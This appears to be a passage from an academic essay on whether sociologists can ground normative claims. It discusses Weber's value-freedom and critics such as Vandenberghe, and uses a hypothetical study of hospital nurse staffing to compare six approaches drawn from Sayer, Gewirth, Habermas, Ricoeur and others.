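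Moral reasons allow something similar. An inquisitor says that he burned a heretic to save other souls from hell. A historian who doesn't believe in hell and thinks it wrong to burn people can still see that, *if* heresy spread like a plague and led to eternal torment, there would be some reason to stop it. She has assessed his reason from within his beliefs, without accepting it. Habermas is right that this has limits. If the inquisitor had said that he burned people only because it was Tuesday, and no further belief made sense of this, she could not understand it as a reason. An interpreter therefore needs a sense of what human beings can find worth doing, but having that sense is far from deciding whether a particular person did right.

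### Whether the rule refutes itself

Vandenberghe also accuses Weber of a performative contradiction, in which a statement conflicts with the act of making it, as when someone says "I was on the boat, it sank, and nobody survived." Vandenberghe thinks "I affirm in a value-neutral way that one ought to be value-neutral" has the same problem. He adds that Weber forbids deriving an "ought" from an "is", but derives a rule about what scientists ought to do from the fact that values differ from facts.

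The first charge fails because Weber never claimed to affirm his rule neutrally. At the end of his remarks on what professors should do in the lecture hall, he says that they are "all matters of evaluation" and that science cannot demonstrate them. His rule concerns what researchers may present as empirical findings, and he does not present the rule itself as one. Similarly, a referee can follow a rule against favouring either team without contradicting himself, even though the rule is not neutral about how to referee.

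The second charge leaves out a premise. Weber says that once we admit that facts and evaluations are different, intellectual honesty requires us to tell our audience which we are giving them. Honesty is a value, so he derives his "ought" from a fact and another "ought", which the rule against deriving an "ought" from facts alone allows.

So value-freedom itself rests on values, and Vandenberghe is right that Weber's position is a moral one which a reasonable person can reject. *Autonomy, asceticism, agonism*, a study of Weber's idea of objectivity, concludes that the idea mainly serves to protect a vision of the good life in which people choose their ultimate values for themselves. Carlson (2016), in *The Kenosis of Sociology, or Sociology & Answerability*, contrasts the "strong programmes" of Marx and Durkheim, which subordinate morality to social science, with Weber's "weak programme",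 which tries to keep moral action free from domination by experts. Someone who thinks universities should mould their students' characters would care less about this freedom than Weber did.

Hammersley offers reasons that even such a person might accept. If sociologists set out to reach conclusions about what is good or bad, they will be tempted to accept evidence for their side too easily and to find fault with the rest. Readers may also mistake a sociologist's opinion about wages for a research finding, because it appears in the same report as her figures. Hammersley admits that researchers who aim at neutrality are often biased too, and that politically committed ones often reach true conclusions. He claims only that aiming at evaluative conclusions is riskier. This empirical claim is plausible, but he supports it with general considerations about motives rather than a comparison of actual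 studies.

He also allows sociologists to draw conditional conclusions about values. The sociologist could tell the cleaning company's owner that *if* nobody who works full-time should have to choose between paying the rent and seeing a dentist, then his wages are too low. Her research supports the claim that his full-time workers face this choice, and the owner can see which principle he would have to reject to avoid the conclusion.

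### Moral truth and what sociologists study

The sociologist Gabriel Abend argued in 2008 that sociologists of morality had mixed together two questions, whether there are moral truths and whether sociologists should be value-free. He described two approaches, though no sociologist follows either one perfectly. On the Weberian approach, there are no moral truths to discover, and research on morality can and should be value-free. On the Durkheimian approach, there are moral truths, and such research neither can nor should be value-free.

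Suppose a historian wants to explain why most people in Britain came to believe that slavery was wrong. On the Durkheimian approach, she could say that they finally saw the truth, whereas the Weberian approach requires her to find the explanation in sermons, slave revolts, sugar prices and newspapers, and to explain an earlier generation's belief that slavery was acceptable in the same way. Abend recommends staying agnostic about whether there are moral truths but proceeding as though there were none. He offers this only as advice to sociologists who want good explanations of people's moral beliefs, so he avoids the inconsistency of which Vandenberghe accuses Weber.

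Abend grants that factual statements presuppose value judgements, but he denies that this turns sociologists into "moral philosophers in disguise". The phrase is the sociologist Alan Wolfe's, and Vandenberghe uses it as an epigraph. Abend seems right, since someone can spend her life practising a "moral science", in Durkheim's sense of "moral", without saying what anybody ought to do.

Abend's advice probably works well for the historian of slavery, but it is less satisfactory if moral perception sometimes explains belief, as Putnam's sentence about the cruel regime suggests. A slave who believed that his owner was wronging him may have believed it partly because he could see what was happening to him. A historian who proceeds as though there were no moral truths can describe what he saw, such as the whip and the sale of his children, but she cannot say that he saw it correctly. She may consider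 this a real omission, but to fill it she would need an argument that slavery is wrong, and historical evidence such as parish records and sugar prices would not give her one.

The French sociologist Nathalie Heinich goes further than Abend in defending neutrality, and has built much of her work on it. She studied the quarrel over the striped columns that the artist Daniel Buren installed in the courtyard of the Palais-Royal in Paris in 1986. Opponents said that the columns spoiled a historic monument, wasted public money or were not art, while admirers praised their originality. Heinich asks which values each side appealed to and why the two sides talked past each other. Such an account is possible only because she doesn't take sides, since a reader who suspected her of defending Buren would doubt that she had given his opponents their best arguments.

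Vandenberghe objects that Heinich invokes Weber polemically, to attack her opponents in the profession. In his view, the distinction between the analyst's values and the actors' values is only analytical, and it breaks down once we see the sociologist as another actor on a scientific battlefield. He is right that Heinich is an actor and that she evaluates her colleagues' work, sometimes harshly. But this shows only that she evaluates as a colleague. To show that she also did so in her account of the columns, he would have to point to a passage in which her own taste had replaced or distorted the taste of the people she was describing. If he found one, her readers could use the distinction between her values and the actors' values to correct it.

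Vandenberghe wants sociologists to practise "participant evaluation", which means judging the evaluations of the people they observe in order to understand them better. His reason is that these people constantly judge and criticise each other. But people also pray, and an atheist can write a good book about a monastery without joining in the prayers. Suppose a sociologist spends a year with a company's cleaners and learns that they think their wages are unjust, what they mean by that, and which comparisons convinced them. She may well agree with them, and as someone who deliberates and evaluates herself, she will have to decide what to do about it. But the fact that they judge their wages unjust doesn't show that the wages are unjust, so she needs a reason of her own if she wants to tell the owner that the cleaners are right.

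## Ways for a social scientist to ground a normative claim

Suppose a sociologist, Nadia, has spent a year studying the strike at Ines's hospital. She has the rosters, interviews with forty nurses and a dozen managers, and notes from many night shifts. She wants to conclude that "the hospital ought to raise staffing levels", meaning seven day nurses instead of five for the twenty-eight surgical patients. Many of her colleagues would encourage her. Misra (2025) reports a growing consensus that sociologists should use their work to create a more just and humane world, and Halewood thinks that relating systematic knowledge to what ought to be done is central to sociology. But the hospital's finance director will still want to know why he ought to pay for two more nurses.

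Nadia's findings do not by themselves show whether the hospital should change the roster. In *Why do sociologists think that they are critical theorists?*, Heath discusses three kinds of finding that sociologists often mistake for moral conclusions. Nadia may find that nurses who complain about the roster get the worst shifts. But sanctions back every social rule, and whether enforcing one is good or bad depends on the rule. She may find that the figure of five nurses dates from an old budget cut and has no medical basis, which shows that the hospital can change it but not that it should. Or she may trace late medication to understaffing and conclude that the nurses are not to blame. Heath warns that if having a cause were enough to excuse people, it would excuse everyone, including the managers who wrote the roster.

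So Nadia needs a premise about what is good or right, or about what the hospital owes people. She could look for one in at least six places.

### The nurses' own criticisms

Vandenberghe would tell her to begin with what the nurses think is wrong. He complains that moral philosophers deal with ideal actors in ideal worlds. His "descriptive ethics" studies philosophers' ideas of the good and the just together with how people use such ideas in real situations. He expects the philosophy to sharpen the description, and the description to improve the prescriptions. When a nurse says that managers see her as a pair of hands, a sociologist who has read Kant may recognise an objection to using people merely as means, and ask her about it.

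The method that goes with this is participant evaluation. In ordinary participant observation, a researcher joins in people's lives and explains their morals without judging them. Vandenberghe wants her to take up the philosopher's position as well, speaking in her own name and defending her judgement against real or imagined opponents until it might satisfy a judge who represented all of humanity. He hopes this will avoid both relativism and the idea that people simply choose their values, while doing justice to the actors' intuitions.

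Nadia's argument would go like this:

1. The nurses complain that they cannot give patients pain relief on time.
2. The hospital exists to look after patients, and its charter promises that nobody will wait in avoidable pain.
3. With five nurses on the ward, the hospital breaks this promise.
4. By its own ideals, therefore, it ought to employ more.

Step 2 relies on Vandenberghe's view that every institution has a founding ideal, which shapes its organisation and aims. He thinks even financial markets have a moral background against which people can judge their excesses. Following Alain Caillé, he also recommends comparing the values a society declares with those it practises. Philosophers call this immanent criticism, because the critic judges an institution by its own standards.

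The actors contribute a great deal here. The nurses supply the complaint, and they know what the ideal means in practice on a night shift. As Boltanski found with the letter writers, people also generally know how to turn a grievance into a public cause. *The perception of value* raises a doubt about this kind of social theory, which Charles Taylor also defended. If the aim is to reform a practice by clarifying its point, it is not obvious what observation adds to what a philosopher could work out from an armchair. Nadia can answer that observation reveals facts no philosopher could learn from the word "care". Suppose she noticed that when nurses are rushed, they first give up sitting with patients who haven't asked for anything, and that this is when they would have spotted a bleed.

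She still needs the premise that the ideal is a good one and that the nurses have understood it correctly. Managers are also actors with a critical sense. They may tell her that the hospital also promised to operate on everyone who needs surgery, and that it can pay for seven nurses only by closing beds. Participant evaluation requires her to judge between the nurses and the managers, but Vandenberghe gives her no test for doing so. The hospital could also remove the inconsistency by rewriting its charter. And some institutions should not live up to their ideals. An eviction firm that prides itself on speed falls short of its ideal whenever a family gets an extra week, but that is no reason for it to evict people faster.

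### Suffering and flourishing

In *Values within reason*, Sayer (2017) imagines a doctor who takes your blood pressure and then refuses to say whether the result is good or bad, because that would be a value judgement. You would doubt that she was a doctor. Sayer thinks that social scientists are in much the same position, since they also study beings who can flourish or suffer. The statement "Millions of people are suffering in Syria" both evaluates their condition and is true or false. He thinks that understanding what suffering is includes knowing that it is bad.

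On this approach, Nadia would report that patients lie in pain for longer than they need to and that nurses go home exhausted and ashamed of their work. Both are bad for the people concerned. More nurses would reduce both, so the hospital has a reason to hire them. Sayer, using an idea of Taylor's, says that such an account creates a "value-slope", which inclines the reader towards a conclusion without logically entailing it. The finance director can *undermine* the account by denying that patients wait long or that waiting harms them. Or he can *override* it by accepting all this and arguing that something else matters more, such as the children's clinic, which the money would have to come from. Setting out the dispute this way is useful because he can see exactly what he would have to show.

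Sayer describes people as constantly monitoring how their lives are going and forming attachments whose fate affects their well-being. This explains why bad staffing harms Ines in a way it does not harm Karl, who cares only about his pay. Ines cares about the patients and has to watch herself neglect them. But the patients' pain would matter even if they could not evaluate anything, so this second way depends less on the deliberating actor than one would expect from Vandenberghe's sentence.

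Sayer dismisses the rule that no "ought" follows from an "is" partly because a starving person needs food, not a logical argument. That is true of the starving person, but whoever has the food may ask for an argument. The doctor can move easily from "your blood pressure is too high" to "you ought to do something about it" because her patient wants to be well. The finance director is not in pain himself, so Nadia needs a premise about the hospital's responsibility. This is easy to supply because the hospital admitted these patients and they cannot fetch their own morphine. She also needs a premise about priority, and the second way often fails at this point. She can know that late pain relief is bad for surgical patients without knowing whether it is worse than a longer wait for a new hip.

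People also disagree about what flourishing is. Sayer allows that they can be mistaken about it, but so can the sociologist who corrects them. His best safeguard against such mistakes comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's discussion of research on divorce. Researchers who saw divorce only as a problem overlooked benefits that some people found in it, while those with more mixed views asked questions that revealed them. Anderson concludes that the danger is in holding values dogmatically.

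The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has worked out more detailed rules for claims like Nadia's. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018) she discusses "mixed claims", which assert a causal or statistical relation but contain at least one variable whose definition presupposes a value judgement. One example is "Understaffing lowers nurses' well-being", whose truth depends partly on whether well-being means feeling content, getting what one wants or doing something worthwhile. Alexandrova wants researchers to keep such claims, because a science of well-being needs some view of what well-being is. She worries, though, that researchers may build in a value without noticing it, or impose one that the people they study would reject.

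Alexandrova recommends that researchers state the value assumptions in their measures, check whether the result holds under the other definitions that people defend, and consult the people the research concerns. Suppose that with seven nurses on the ward, Nadia's nurses felt they were doing their job properly but were no more cheerful than before. Nadia would then have to report that the benefit depends on which definition of well-being one accepts, and ask the nurses which comes closer to what they mean by a good working life. In later work with Mark Fabian and others, Alexandrova helped a British charity, Turn2us, and people who had lived through financial hardship decide together what thriving means and how to measure it. Her recommendations make Nadia's claims about harm more trustworthy, but they don't supply the premise about priority, because a mixed claim is about what affects well-being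 and not about what a hospital owes to whom.

### Rights that any actor must claim

If Gewirth's argument worked, Nadia could ignore everyone's ideals and opinions, because every actor would have to accept that all actors have a right to life, health and freedom. The hospital would then violate a patient's rights by leaving too few nurses on the ward to notice his wound infection, since he may die of it. This argument relies on the actor more than any of the others do, because its whole justification comes from what someone must accept in order to act at all.

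Nadia would also have to show that the right is a right to receive help, because the hospital can respect it only by spending money, whereas a burglar can respect a householder's rights by staying at home. Gewirth thinks that people have to help others keep their basic well-being if they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves, and he expects institutions to organise much of this help. But a hospital has no well-being of its own to weigh against the patient's, and the money for two more nurses would come from taxpayers or from other patients' care. Nadia can use Gewirth's levels of well-being to rank preventing deaths above sending managers on courses, but not to choose between surgical patients and those in intensive care, who need the same thing.

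The argument also fits some patients badly. Many people who break a hip have dementia, and Gewirth grants full rights only to those who can act for purposes of their own. He grants others rights in proportion to how close they come to having this ability. Nadia would hardly want to conclude that a confused old man has a weaker right to morphine than the teacher in the next bed.

The argument fails at the inference from needing something to having a right to it, so it would not persuade a finance director who cared only about his own career. But few finance directors would deny that their patients have a right to life or health. If this director accepts that they have equal rights, he has granted the premise that Gewirth could not prove. Nadia can then use the rest of the argument, but she would be relying on what the director believes about his patients, not on the nature of action.

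### What everyone affected could accept

Habermas agrees with Kant that valid moral norms must be acceptable to everyone, but denies that a person can identify these norms by reasoning on their own. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, suggests that Kant trusted each individual to imagine everyone else's situation only because he overlooked that people with different histories understand themselves and the world differently. For example, if Nadia tries to imagine what an eighty-year-old patient would accept, she may only be imagining what she herself would accept at eighty.

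Habermas therefore replaces Kant's test with a discourse principle, (D). Under (D), a norm can count as valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, a discussion decided only by the better argument. He adds a principle of universalisation, (U), as a rule for arguing about moral norms. Under (U), a norm is valid when all those affected could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance for each person's interests and values.

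Habermas explains where these principles come from by describing people in a modern society who no longer share a way of life. They still give each other reasons about right and wrong, and they don't want to settle their disputes by force or mere compromise. When they try to agree on what a good life is, their strong evaluations lead them to different answers. But they are still deliberating together, so Habermas looks for a standard in the form of that activity. Anyone who argues seriously has to let others speak, answer their objections, and include everyone who has something relevant to contribute. He presents (D) as a hypothesis and says that (U) is at first only a proposal.

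To use this test, Nadia has to turn her sentence about one hospital into a general norm, perhaps that hospitals must employ enough nurses to relieve severe pain promptly, even if other treatment then takes longer. The people affected include nurses, taxpayers, current patients and those waiting for an operation. Someone on the waiting list might have to wait longer, but he might well accept the norm because he will be on the ward himself next year. The norm looks like a good candidate. Whether it requires seven nurses on this ward is a separate question about how to apply it.

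For Habermas, a norm's validity depends on the free agreement of actors who deliberate together. He therefore avoids the difficulty that defeated Gewirth and Korsgaard, who started with a single actor and then tried to extend the argument to others.

Nobody has held the discussion, so Nadia can only predict what people would agree to. Her forty interviews are not a substitute, because the nurses never had to answer a taxpayer or a man waiting for a hip replacement. A panel of patients, staff and local residents would give her better evidence, although it might meet for only one weekend, with the finance director doing most of the talking. The negotiations that ended the strike would not count, because Habermas distinguishes agreement for reasons that convince everyone from a contract that each side signs for its own advantage. The union may have accepted six nurses only because its strike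 fund was running out.

Habermas also holds that agreement helps to *make* a norm valid, whereas it merely indicates that a factual statement is true. The problem is that a patient left in pain seems to have a good objection before anybody has discussed it, and the participants would presumably reject the norm because of that objection. Habermas answers that discovery and construction are interwoven in moral insight. He may be right, but the more moral insight depends on discovery, the more Nadia could achieve simply by finding out what reasons the patients have.

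The theory also does not bind people who refuse to take part. Habermas thinks that strategic uses of language, such as bluffing in a negotiation, depend on its ordinary use to reach understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, most commentators agree that his arguments fail to establish this, although some think a better argument could. A director who regards every meeting as a contest can understand Nadia's reasons without accepting them. Habermas also grants that consensus does not lead directly to action, so a director who was sincerely convinced on Tuesday might still leave the roster unchanged on Wednesday.

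### A good life in just institutions

Vandenberghe organises his history of moral philosophy around a phrase from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's *Oneself as Another* (1990). Garcia (2025) gives Ricoeur's definition of the ethical perspective as "aiming at the good life with and for others in just institutions". Vandenberghe associates the good life with Aristotle, living with and for others with Augustine and the Scottish Enlightenment, and just institutions with Kant and Hegel. He thinks all these layers are still present in how people in the West judge their lives.

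Ricoeur's theory starts with the ethical *aim*, because people want to live well before they think about rules. But people also deceive and exploit each other in pursuit of what they want, so the aim has to pass the test of a moral *norm*, which Ricoeur understands much as Kant did. Norms can conflict, or hurt the person they should protect. In such cases, Ricoeur appeals to *practical wisdom*, which means returning to the original aim and looking for an action that suits the person affected while departing from the rule as little as possible. A doctor whose patient is terrified of hearing that they are dying might tell the truth slowly, over several visits, and let the patient decide how much to ask.

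Nadia could start from the aim that the nurses and patients share, a ward where people recover and the staff can be glad of their work. She would then ask whether that aim passes the test of a norm. Paying for the extra nurses by cutting the cleaners' sick pay would fail that test, because the hospital would be treating the cleaners as mere means. A rule of four patients per nurse on every ward would leave intensive care dangerously short of nurses and rehabilitation with idle ones. Using practical wisdom, she would recommend different numbers for different wards and perhaps suggest starting with surgery. Her original sentence would become more precise as she tried to justify it, as often happens when people deliberate about their ends.

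Ricoeur's actor wants to live well and can be hurt. In *Capable Agents and Just Institutions*, Dale-Ferguson (2019) points out that for Ricoeur the sense of justice first appears in the cry "Unjust!" Dale-Ferguson adds that justice should prevent future wrongs as well as repair past ones, and proposes that a just institution limits people's capacities least and attends especially to the least capable. A patient on the first night after an operation is a clear example, since he may be unable to reach a glass of water.

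Ricoeur assumes that the aim itself includes other people, so he does not have to derive concern for them from concern for oneself. But Karl's aim includes nobody else, and nothing in the theory shows that he is mistaken. The order of aim, norm and wisdom also gives only limited support to the claim that practical philosophy comes first. Ricoeur does put a conception of the good life before moral norms, but that conception already belongs to moral philosophy unless one restricts the subject to obligation.

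The theory is least clear about institutions. Dale-Ferguson finds that Ricoeur never settled what an institution is. He wrote mostly about law and politics but also counted language as an institution, and he moved from face-to-face relations to institutions without explaining the step. This matters for Nadia because the hospital may be dividing an inadequate budget as fairly as anyone could. The injustice would then lie with the ministry that set the budget, and her sentence would name the wrong body. Dale-Ferguson borrows the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea that institutions consist of practices that people sustain through rules and resources. Nadia can therefore look at how someone writes the roster each month, what the budget allows and who could change either, which helps her decide whom to address. It will not settle a disagreement between two experienced ward sisters who have both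 thought hard about where the extra nurses should go, since practical wisdom has no procedure for that.

### Conditional advice

Weber would have told Nadia to make her claim conditional and say that if the hospital wants fewer surgical patients to die, it ought to employ more nurses. The hospital chooses the goal, and she supplies evidence about how to reach it. The evidence is good. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2014) studied more than 420,000 surgical patients in 300 hospitals across nine European countries, and found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with seven per cent higher odds of dying within thirty days. Well-staffed hospitals may be better in other ways too, so the extra nurses may not explain the whole difference. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared Queensland hospitals that had to meet a minimum nurse-to-patient ratio with hospitals that did not. They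 estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions had saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

A finance director can use this advice whatever his moral philosophy. Even Karl could use it if the hospital paid him a bonus for saving lives. Nadia should also tell the director about other means, such as better monitors, that might prevent the same deaths for less.

The weakness is that Nadia cannot drop the "if" when she learns that the hospital has the end. A sociologist could correctly tell the manager who wants the strike to collapse that he has to frighten certain nurses to succeed. It doesn't follow that he ought to frighten them, because he could give up the end instead. Likewise, Nadia can conclude that the hospital *ought* to raise staffing only if saving patients' lives is an end it ought to have. The gap is easy to miss because hardly anyone disputes that it ought to have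 that end.

Robert Bellah thought social scientists should not leave ends to their clients. In *Social Science as Practical Reason* (1982), he contrasted a technological social science, which offers more effective means to whoever is in charge, with a practical one in Aristotle's tradition, which reasons about ends together with fellow citizens. He and his colleagues applied the practical approach in *Habits of the Heart* (1985), a study of how middle-class Americans talk about their commitments. They openly raised their own questions in interviews. When a businessman, Brian Palmer, condemned lying, the interviewer repeatedly asked him why it was wrong.

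Nadia could interview the finance director like that. He might say that the hospital's purpose is to treat as many people as possible. She could ask whether he would be satisfied if it sent his mother home early and in pain, and he might reply that he had only ever meant treating people *properly*. She would have helped him to specify his end, and could drop the "if" when talking to him. But he might also have given that answer only to end the conversation. *The Cryptonormative Swamp* (2018) takes a position close to Bellah's, that sociologists can and should contribute to normative inquiry straight away. It offers the American sociologist James Coleman as a model, because he followed his research on unequal schooling with work on Rawls's and Robert Nozick's theories of justice. Coleman's example is encouraging, but two political philosophers can still disagree widely when they have the same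 facts about schools.

### Principles that sociologists already hold

By 2023 Vandenberghe had a shorter answer to where sociologists get their moral premises, which is that they already have them. He argues that sociology is a product of modern society and endorses the principles of subjectivity and liberty on which modern societies rest. When sociologists criticise discrimination or alienation, they uphold these principles against people who violate them in practice. He thinks they should reaffirm this liberal communitarianism when authoritarian governments attack the discipline.

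Nadia's case fits this range quite well. If she objects that nurses have no say over their rosters, she appeals to autonomy, which is at the liberal end. If she objects that they can no longer recognise themselves in their work, she is closer to the communitarian end. *Between Description and Evaluation*, a survey of celebrated sociological studies, similarly finds appeals to justice and to the good life across different types of study, and locates them in the studies' explanations themselves. Even describing nurses as having little "agency" may suggest that they ought to have more.

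But showing that sociologists hold certain principles does not justify them. Eugenics was also a product of modern society, and many respectable scientists once took it for granted. Vandenberghe's observation instead helps Nadia identify what she has probably been assuming. She can then write the assumption down and ask whether the finance director has any reason to share it.

The philosophy Vandenberghe offers social scientists for grounding normative claims has two gaps, which he acknowledges in footnotes. He says he will systematically leave out consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions or policies by their outcomes. He wants an alternative to utilitarianism and works with a group around Caillé that opposes it throughout the social sciences. The group mainly objects to the picture of people as always calculating their own advantage. But one can reject that picture and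 still be a consequentialist, since it is a theory of how people behave, not of how to judge what they do.

The omission matters because a consequentialist would ask Nadia the hardest question. If the money for two nurses' salaries would save more lives at a vaccination clinic, the consequentialist would tell the hospital, or whoever funds it, to pay for the clinic. Vandenberghe might answer that the hospital has already accepted responsibility for its patients and cannot abandon them to save more lives elsewhere. I find that answer fairly persuasive, but he would have to argue for it, and a history of ethics that leaves out consequentialism doesn't help a reader do so. Nadia would do better to borrow from Habermas and Weber, who both insist on considering consequences although neither was a utilitarian.

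The other gap is that Vandenberghe discusses only Western philosophy. He says frankly that he doesn't know other traditions well enough, but the gap is still a problem by his own standard, since he wants sociologists to know philosophical systems so that they can describe people's moral lives better. Many hospitals in Europe and North America rely on nurses trained in the Philippines, India or Nigeria. A Filipino nurse might say she did not strike because she owed *utang na loob*, a debt of gratitude, to a ward sister who had helped her bring her children over. If Nadia had read only Vandenberghe's canon, she might record this as loyalty or an exchange of favours, and miss that the nurse does not expect the debt ever to end.

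Anthropologists have thought about this problem for longer. Henig and Strhan (2022), in *Introduction*, report Louis Dumont's remark that we can speak of "our values and their values" but not of our good and their good. Talking of values lets anthropologists describe what different people seek without imposing their own idea of the good. Henig and Strhan also discuss Joel Robbins's complaint that many of his colleagues turned to studying suffering, which seems the same everywhere, and lost interest in the different things people hope for. Sayer's approach faces a similar risk, because pain after surgery is probably bad in any culture, but nurses from different backgrounds may disagree about whether a good nurse protects her free evenings.

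A principle's origin does not determine whether it is true, so the idea that patients have equal rights could be correct even if only Europeans had thought of it. But someone who has considered only one tradition cannot know whether the others contain a good objection. Considering more traditions will also make Nadia's choice harder, because she can use Dumont's vocabulary to describe several sets of values but not to decide which the hospital should follow.

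### The six ways compared

| Way | What actors contribute | Further premise | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors' own criticisms | The complaint and the ideal behind it | The ideal is sound and the critics understand it | The hospital drops the ideal or cites another |
| Flourishing | Concerns that can go well or badly | The hospital is responsible, and no other need matters more | Ranking one need against another |
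| Rights of every actor | The needs that all action involves | People owe each other help, not only restraint | From needing something to having a right to it |
| Fair discussion | Reasons, and everyone's free agreement | What all could accept is valid | Nobody has held the discussion |
| Good life in just institutions | An aim that already includes others | The hospital is the institution that can act | "Institution" is unclear, and wise people disagree |
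| Conditional advice | The end | The hospital ought to have that end | Someone who rejects the end |

All six ways seem to support Nadia's case for more nurses, but in most of them she relies on much the same judgement, that a hospital owes prompt care to the people it admits. This judgement appears as the charter's ideal, the hospital's responsibility for suffering, the patient's right to help, and the reason why saving lives is an end the hospital ought to have. If she counts each of these as separate support, she makes the mistake that Daniels warned against. Discussion adds something different if people who did not start from that judgement come to accept it. Evidence about deaths and costs also adds something different, because she can check it without relying on that judgement.

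For most audiences, the social scientist would do best to combine conditional advice with Sayer's account of harm. She can use the evidence about deaths to show the finance director what more nurses would achieve, and the description of the ward to explain why he should care about more than the death rate. The nurses' criticisms help her find harms that a table of deaths leaves out. If the director accepts that the hospital owes its patients prompt care, they can focus on their real disagreement, which is probably about the waiting list. If he denies it, she will have to defend it as moral philosophers do, with cases, comparisons and answers to objections, and her year on the wards will give her better cases than most philosophers have.

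### What a researcher should disclose

When Nadia publishes, her readers need to see which parts of her conclusion come from the research, so she should state her value premise in its own sentence and say whether it is hers, the nurses' or the hospital's. If she writes that staffing was "unsafe" or that nurses were "exploited", Alexandrova's rules for well-being apply to those words too.

She should also say where her values affected the stages of the study before the conclusion. LSE's *Objectivity in interpretative sociology* (2025) points to normative issues in choosing a project, asking a question, collecting and examining materials, and generating findings and stories. If the union helped her find interviewees, for instance, readers should know, since nurses who opposed the strike may have been less willing to talk to her. Readers should also know whom she didn't ask. The people on the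 waiting list never appear on a ward, so a year of observing wards will leave them out unless she looks for them elsewhere.

Finally, she should tell readers who would be worse off under the change, and how confident she is in the facts and, separately, in the value premise. Nadia might be fairly sure that two more nurses would shorten the wait for pain relief, less sure how many deaths they would prevent, and quite certain that the hospital owes its patients prompt care. She could add that she interviewed nobody who was waiting for an operation, and that some of those people would wait longer if the hospital closed beds to pay for the nurses. A reader who thinks their claim is as strong as the ward patients' claim could then accept all her figures but reject her recommendation.
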